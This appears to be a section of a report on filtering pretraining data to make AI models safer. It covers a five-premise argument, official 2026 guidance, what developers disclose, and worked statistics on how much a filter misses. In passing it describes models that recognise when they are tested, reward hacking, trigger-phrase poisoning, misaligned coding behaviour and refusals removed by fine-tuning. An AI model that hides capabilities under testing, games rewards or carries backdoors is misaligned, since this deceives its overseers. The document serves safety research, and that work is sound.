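### Knowledge and propensity

*Deep Ignorance* offers a possible explanation for why filtering succeeded for biology but had disappointing results for toxicity. The paper suggests that bad data can help with propensities, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests, because these require no precise knowledge. Scientific and engineering knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a model cannot easily reconstruct it if a filter removes that part. The evidence included the team's retest of safety-filtered models.

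The idea fits most of the experiments, but they differ in what they measured as well as in what they removed. Filtering worked in both cases before researchers tried to correct the models. The model trained without 4chan text wrote fewer insults, and the models trained without biology papers knew less biology. But filtering made toxic behaviour harder to correct, whereas filtering and circuit breaking worked better together against hazardous biology than either did alone. This contrast supports the hypothesis better than the scores before correction do, although no single study has removed both a kind of knowledge and a propensity from the same data and then applied the same corrections.

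The 2026 studies mostly support the claim about knowledge at the time of release. They give weaker support to the claim that filtering builds a robust safeguard, because models relearned medicine and viral proteins with little training. *Beyond Safe Data* also showed that a model could produce unsafe answers about invented drugs after training on only safe sentences about them. Filtering depends on the dangerous knowledge coming from a small, separable set of pages, which is not true of all precise knowledge.

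This suggests sorting cases by how widely the relevant text is spread. Persuasion, for example, would be hard to filter out because a model can learn it from advertisements, court speeches, novels and forum arguments, and removing them all would leave little worthwhile prose. None of these studies tested filtering out persuasion, but if the hypothesis is right, it would fail.

Hacking is a more mixed case because it relies on both specific facts and general skill. The details of one known flaw in one version of a program are precise and may appear on only a few pages. Spotting a new flaw draws on ordinary programming knowledge, much of which a model that can repair code already has. Filtering might therefore remove the details of known flaws but not the skill of finding new ones, and a model with web access could look those details up. Lee and colleagues also tried their method on cybersecurity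 questions, where it balanced safety and usefulness better than the unlearning and refusal methods they compared. This makes controlling access a plausible alternative where removing knowledge would make a model too much less useful.

Filtering is hardest to assess for knowledge of how developers test and monitor AI systems. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage, and Rathi and Radford expect their own results to extend to text about tests and monitoring. Neither study tried filtering such text. A filter might remove facts about a particular monitoring system, because they are precise. But even without those facts, a model may be able to infer from an artificial prompt that someone is testing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on whether developers can prevent this kind of awareness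 is still at an early stage.

Removing such text could also backfire. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter considered a model that has never read about reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. The model might discover reward hacking less often during training. But if it did, and training rewarded it, the model would lack the context to recognise the behaviour as a fault, and might change for the worse and correct itself less. Nobody has tested this prediction, but it resembles the results with insecure code, where training on the same answers did broad harm or almost none, depending on how the prompt explained them.

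## The argument from filtered data to a safe model

A developer who presents data filtering as a reason to trust a model is relying on several assumptions at once. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The unwanted trait comes from identifiable training data.
2. The filter finds nearly all of that data.
3. Removing it costs little that the developer wants to keep, including the model's ability to recognise the bad thing.
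4. The model can't rebuild the trait from the data that remains.
5. The effect survives fine-tuning, search tools and prompts.

If all five hold, filtering has made the model safe from that trait with acceptable drawbacks. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true. In practice they aren't independent, because pages the filter misses can also help the model rebuild the trait.

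It is easier to support the weaker conclusion that a filtered model is harder to misuse than an unfiltered one, because the developer only has to remove enough data to make a measurable difference. A company that runs the model on its own computers and doesn't offer fine-tuning also has less to prove about fine-tuning than one that publishes the weights.

### Testing the premises

A model's knowledge of the biology behind weapons probably comes from identifiable data, since the model learns most of it from technical papers and manuals. The clearest result against premise 1 is subliminal learning, in which a preference for a particular animal passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. For most traits, developers have to guess at the source. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes,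 universities and civil society, calls for better ways to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Tracing could suggest what to remove, but the developer would still have to retrain without those examples to confirm that they caused the trait.

A filter can find nearly all of the bad data (premise 2) when that data has a fixed, known form, such as copies of a known illegal image. It does fairly well on junk text and on subjects with a distinctive vocabulary. But token filtering of medical text became much less effective when the classifier's error rate rose slightly, which counts against the premise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) adds that web text comes in many languages, that content moderation carries cultural biases, and that the same passage can be harmful in one context and harmless in another.

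Premise 3 holds for junk text when computing power is scarce. It also held reasonably well for weapons-related biology, where the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. It fails for toxic text, because models trained without toxic pages were worse at recognising toxicity. This can make a model less safe as well as less useful, since a model that doesn't recognise abuse may not refuse to write it.

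Premise 4 is most plausible for exact technical details, because they can rarely be worked out from general principles. The premise failed in the artificial world of invented drugs, where a model trained only on safe sentences about side effects could still name a drug that would cause a given harm. It also failed for image generators, which produced unsafe images although they were trained on none that the classifier had labelled unsafe.

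Premise 5 has the weakest support. It held when researchers retrained the biology-filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same models answered specialist questions well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. For propensities, *Alignment Pretraining* reports that post-training weakened the effects of text about AI misconduct but did not eliminate them, while OpenAI found that the same documents had little lasting effect on a reasoning model.

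### Tolerating bad data doesn't make filtering pointless

The experiments in which models did well after training on bad data don't show that developers can skip filtering. Doing well usually meant a low loss on clean text or good benchmark scores, and neither measures safety. For example, the models trained on planted medical misinformation matched models trained on clean data on standard medical tests.

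Large models can tolerate junk data because they have spare capacity. That capacity also lets them learn a poison recipe that appears only rarely in the training data, which a small model might have dropped in favour of more common patterns. As models grow, filters may therefore matter less for quality and more for keeping dangerous knowledge out. The medical filtering experiments fit this, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size.

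Models also turn out badly when the flaws in their training data are consistent, for example when every fine-tuning answer contains insecure code or when someone has planted a few hundred documents containing an unusual trigger phrase.

The 4chan result is the best evidence for the opposite inference, because after correction the model trained on toxic posts was less toxic than the model trained without them. But that benefit depends on someone making the correction and on the correction lasting. A base model released without it is just more toxic, and users who download a corrected model can undo the correction. A developer who wants a model to understand abuse also doesn't have to train it on raw abuse. In the *Safety Pretraining* experiments, rewritten pages and examples of refusals protected a model better than the original pages did.

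The inference has some support when applied to quality filters. A developer with more computing power than text may benefit from keeping pages that look like junk, but that result doesn't justify keeping a weapons protocol.

### Official guidance

The two official reports from 2026 endorse filtering with reservations. The Singapore Consensus describes training-data curation as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model after release. It also acknowledges that nobody knows which types of capability curation works for, or how to do it well at scale. Experiments are expensive and slow because each one requires pretraining a model.

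Bengio and colleagues make the more specific claim that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. As evidence on narrower behaviours, they cite two papers, the 4chan paper and one by Wei and colleagues on evaluating biological risks in open-weight biology models. Only the 4chan paper is about behaviour in the sense of how a model treats people.

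The remark also combines whether something is knowledge or behaviour with how widely it appears, and these don't always go together. Weapons-related biology is knowledge from a small field, while rudeness is a behaviour that appears in almost every kind of text. How widely the relevant text is scattered explains the existing results better than the breadth of the subject does.

The Singapore Consensus credits "pretraining data engineering", which includes both filtering and adding text, with building strong safeguards against harmful propensities as well as capabilities. The two studies of propensities it cites, *Safety Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining*, got their best results by adding good examples and rewritten pages. So although the Singapore Consensus may look more optimistic, the reports are compatible if filtering mainly affects knowledge and added text affects behaviour.

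The Singapore Consensus proposes that developers share filters for child sexual abuse material, bioweapon protocols and similar content. It argues that filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having such content in its training data. Sharing would help smaller companies most, since they can't afford to build good classifiers for every subject and language. But if developers used the same filters, a page that got past one developer would get past the others too, so independent audits would become more important. For weapons text, a developer may want to keep a secure copy of what it removes, because the suppression method in *DETER* needs such documents.

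Both groups want developers of open-weight models to test what happens when someone retrains a model to cause harm. The Singapore Consensus notes that such tests are still uncommon. Neither report sets a standard for what a filter must achieve. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the Singapore group lists research priorities.

### What developers disclose

Most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, according to Rathi and Radford. Their public descriptions of it are short. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which names only personal information as a target. OpenAI's earlier cards gave more detail. For GPT-5, OpenAI said that its classifiers helped to "prevent" the use of harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote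 "prevent or reduce", which is more cautious and probably more accurate.

The EU's AI Act requires a separate summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company trained the model on more than ten trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI says it may use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching to remove illegal content. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The form has a field for a general description of these measures but none for the amount removed or the filter's accuracy. That field also covers only content that is illegal in the EU, which excludes an ordinary virology paper even if it would be useful to someone building a weapon.

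Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names more categories, including pornography, violent content and material that breaks child sexual abuse laws, and says Google filters harmful content "on a case-by-case basis". The training-data section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which covers a newer model, says only that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

None of these descriptions includes the amount of text removed, the share of harmful text missed or a comparison with a model trained without the filter. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a list of keywords would help people write pages that get past the filter, but publishing an error rate is much less risky.

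Outsiders can't tell what filtering contributed to a model's safety without a comparison. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and credits improvements ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't say how it changed the pretraining data, so the improvement could have come from removing text, adding text or neither.

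A developer can also filter for safety without removing the knowledge that its safety tests measure. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal details from the data. The company says filters for specific harms will come later. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam answered 61% of questions correctly, the highest score of the 13 open models compared. The median expert scores below 31%.

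The test measures answers to questions and doesn't show that Beam could guide someone through an experiment. But the result shows that the filtering Reflection describes should not count as evidence that Beam lacks dangerous biological knowledge. The company rates the biological risk as limited because Beam adds little to what comparable open models already offer. That rating depends on what other models can do, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Beam also has safety training, and it refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's tests, but users who download the weights can remove those refusals with further training.

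OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models more directly. Bengio and colleagues report that the company used some techniques for resisting harmful modification and then fine-tuned the models adversarially, and that the resulting models did not reach its threshold for high capability. This test is stronger evidence about the released models than any description of a filter, but it doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effects of the other safeguards or the models' general limits.

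### What removing 99% of flagged text means

Suppose a developer says that its model is safe because it removed 99% of the text its classifier flagged as dangerous. The figure gives the share of flagged text removed, but safety depends on the share of dangerous text removed. If the classifier flags a share $r$ of the dangerous pages and the developer removes a share $q$ of the flagged pages, chosen without regard to how dangerous they are, the share of dangerous pages removed is

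$$r \times q$$

In a hypothetical collection of a million pages, 10,000 are dangerous. The classifier flags 20,000 pages, including 8,000 of the dangerous ones, so $r$ is 80%. Removing 99% of the flagged pages then removes 79.2% of the dangerous ones and leaves 2,080. Removing every flagged page would still leave 2,000. Raising $r$ to 90%, while still removing 99% of the flagged pages, would help far more, leaving 1,090.

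The developer can estimate how many dangerous pages the classifier missed by having experts read a random sample of the unflagged pages. The sample has to be large, because dangerous pages are rare. In this example, 2,000 of the 980,000 unflagged pages are dangerous, or about one in 490. A sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about one time in eight. When a random sample of $n$ pages contains no dangerous ones, the 95% upper limit on their true share is roughly

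$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 pages this is 0.3%, or 2,940 of the unflagged pages. So even if the sample contained no dangerous pages, the classifier could have missed more than a quarter of all the dangerous pages. A sample of 10,000 would typically contain about 20 dangerous pages, which would imply that the classifier missed between about 1,200 and 3,000. The developer should also report results for each major language and type of source, since an average could hide a language in which the filter hardly works.

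Even if the developer had removed 99% of the dangerous text, the remainder could matter. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, a subject that makes up one token in a million has ten million tokens. Removing 99% of them would leave 100,000, about the length of a novel. Whether a model could learn anything dangerous from that text depends on what it contains and how much the model can infer, so the developer has to test the model as well as the filter.

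### Measurements before and after post-training

The most informative comparison uses two models that differ only in the filter. Both should train on the same number of tokens, with other pages from the same field replacing the ones removed where possible. Before post-training, the developer should measure:

- how much dangerous text the filter missed and how much harmless text it removed, based on expert review of both the kept and the removed pages;
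- how much of the trait each base model has, using questions that a model can't answer by guessing (for knowledge) or its output under ordinary and adversarial prompts (for a propensity);
- how well each model does in neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary biology if the filter targets weapons;
- how well each model recognises the bad thing when it appears.

The developer should then give both models the same post-training and measure:

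- how much of the trait each model still has, since post-training can reverse their order, as it did in the 4chan experiment;
- how often each one refuses harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones on the same subject;
- what each can do with search tools, or with the missing information in the prompt;
- how each behaves when prompts resemble flawed examples that may remain in the training data;
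- how much harmless fine-tuning weakens the protection;
- how many tokens and how much money it takes to restore the trait by deliberate retraining, at least for open-weight models.

The last four matter only where users have that kind of access. A model that can't search the web doesn't need to be tested with search tools, but it would need that test if search were added later.

The developer should also state the limits of its tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026; NeurIPS is a leading AI conference) gives an invented example for a test of weapons-related help. The claim covers one version of one model, with its refusals relaxed and other safeguards switched off, on 2,400 prompts. The developer discloses that nobody has estimated how often the AI judge makes mistakes or checked whether the model behaves differently when it detects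 a test. Even if none of 2,400 randomly chosen prompts produced a harmful answer, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 800, and the result would apply only to prompts of the same kind.

A developer can't afford to train its largest model twice to measure a filter's effect. It can train pairs of smaller models at several sizes and report whether the effect grows or shrinks with size, as Rathi and Radford did for medical text. If the largest pair is much smaller than the released model, the developer should present the expected effect as a projection and base any safety claim on tests of the released model itself.
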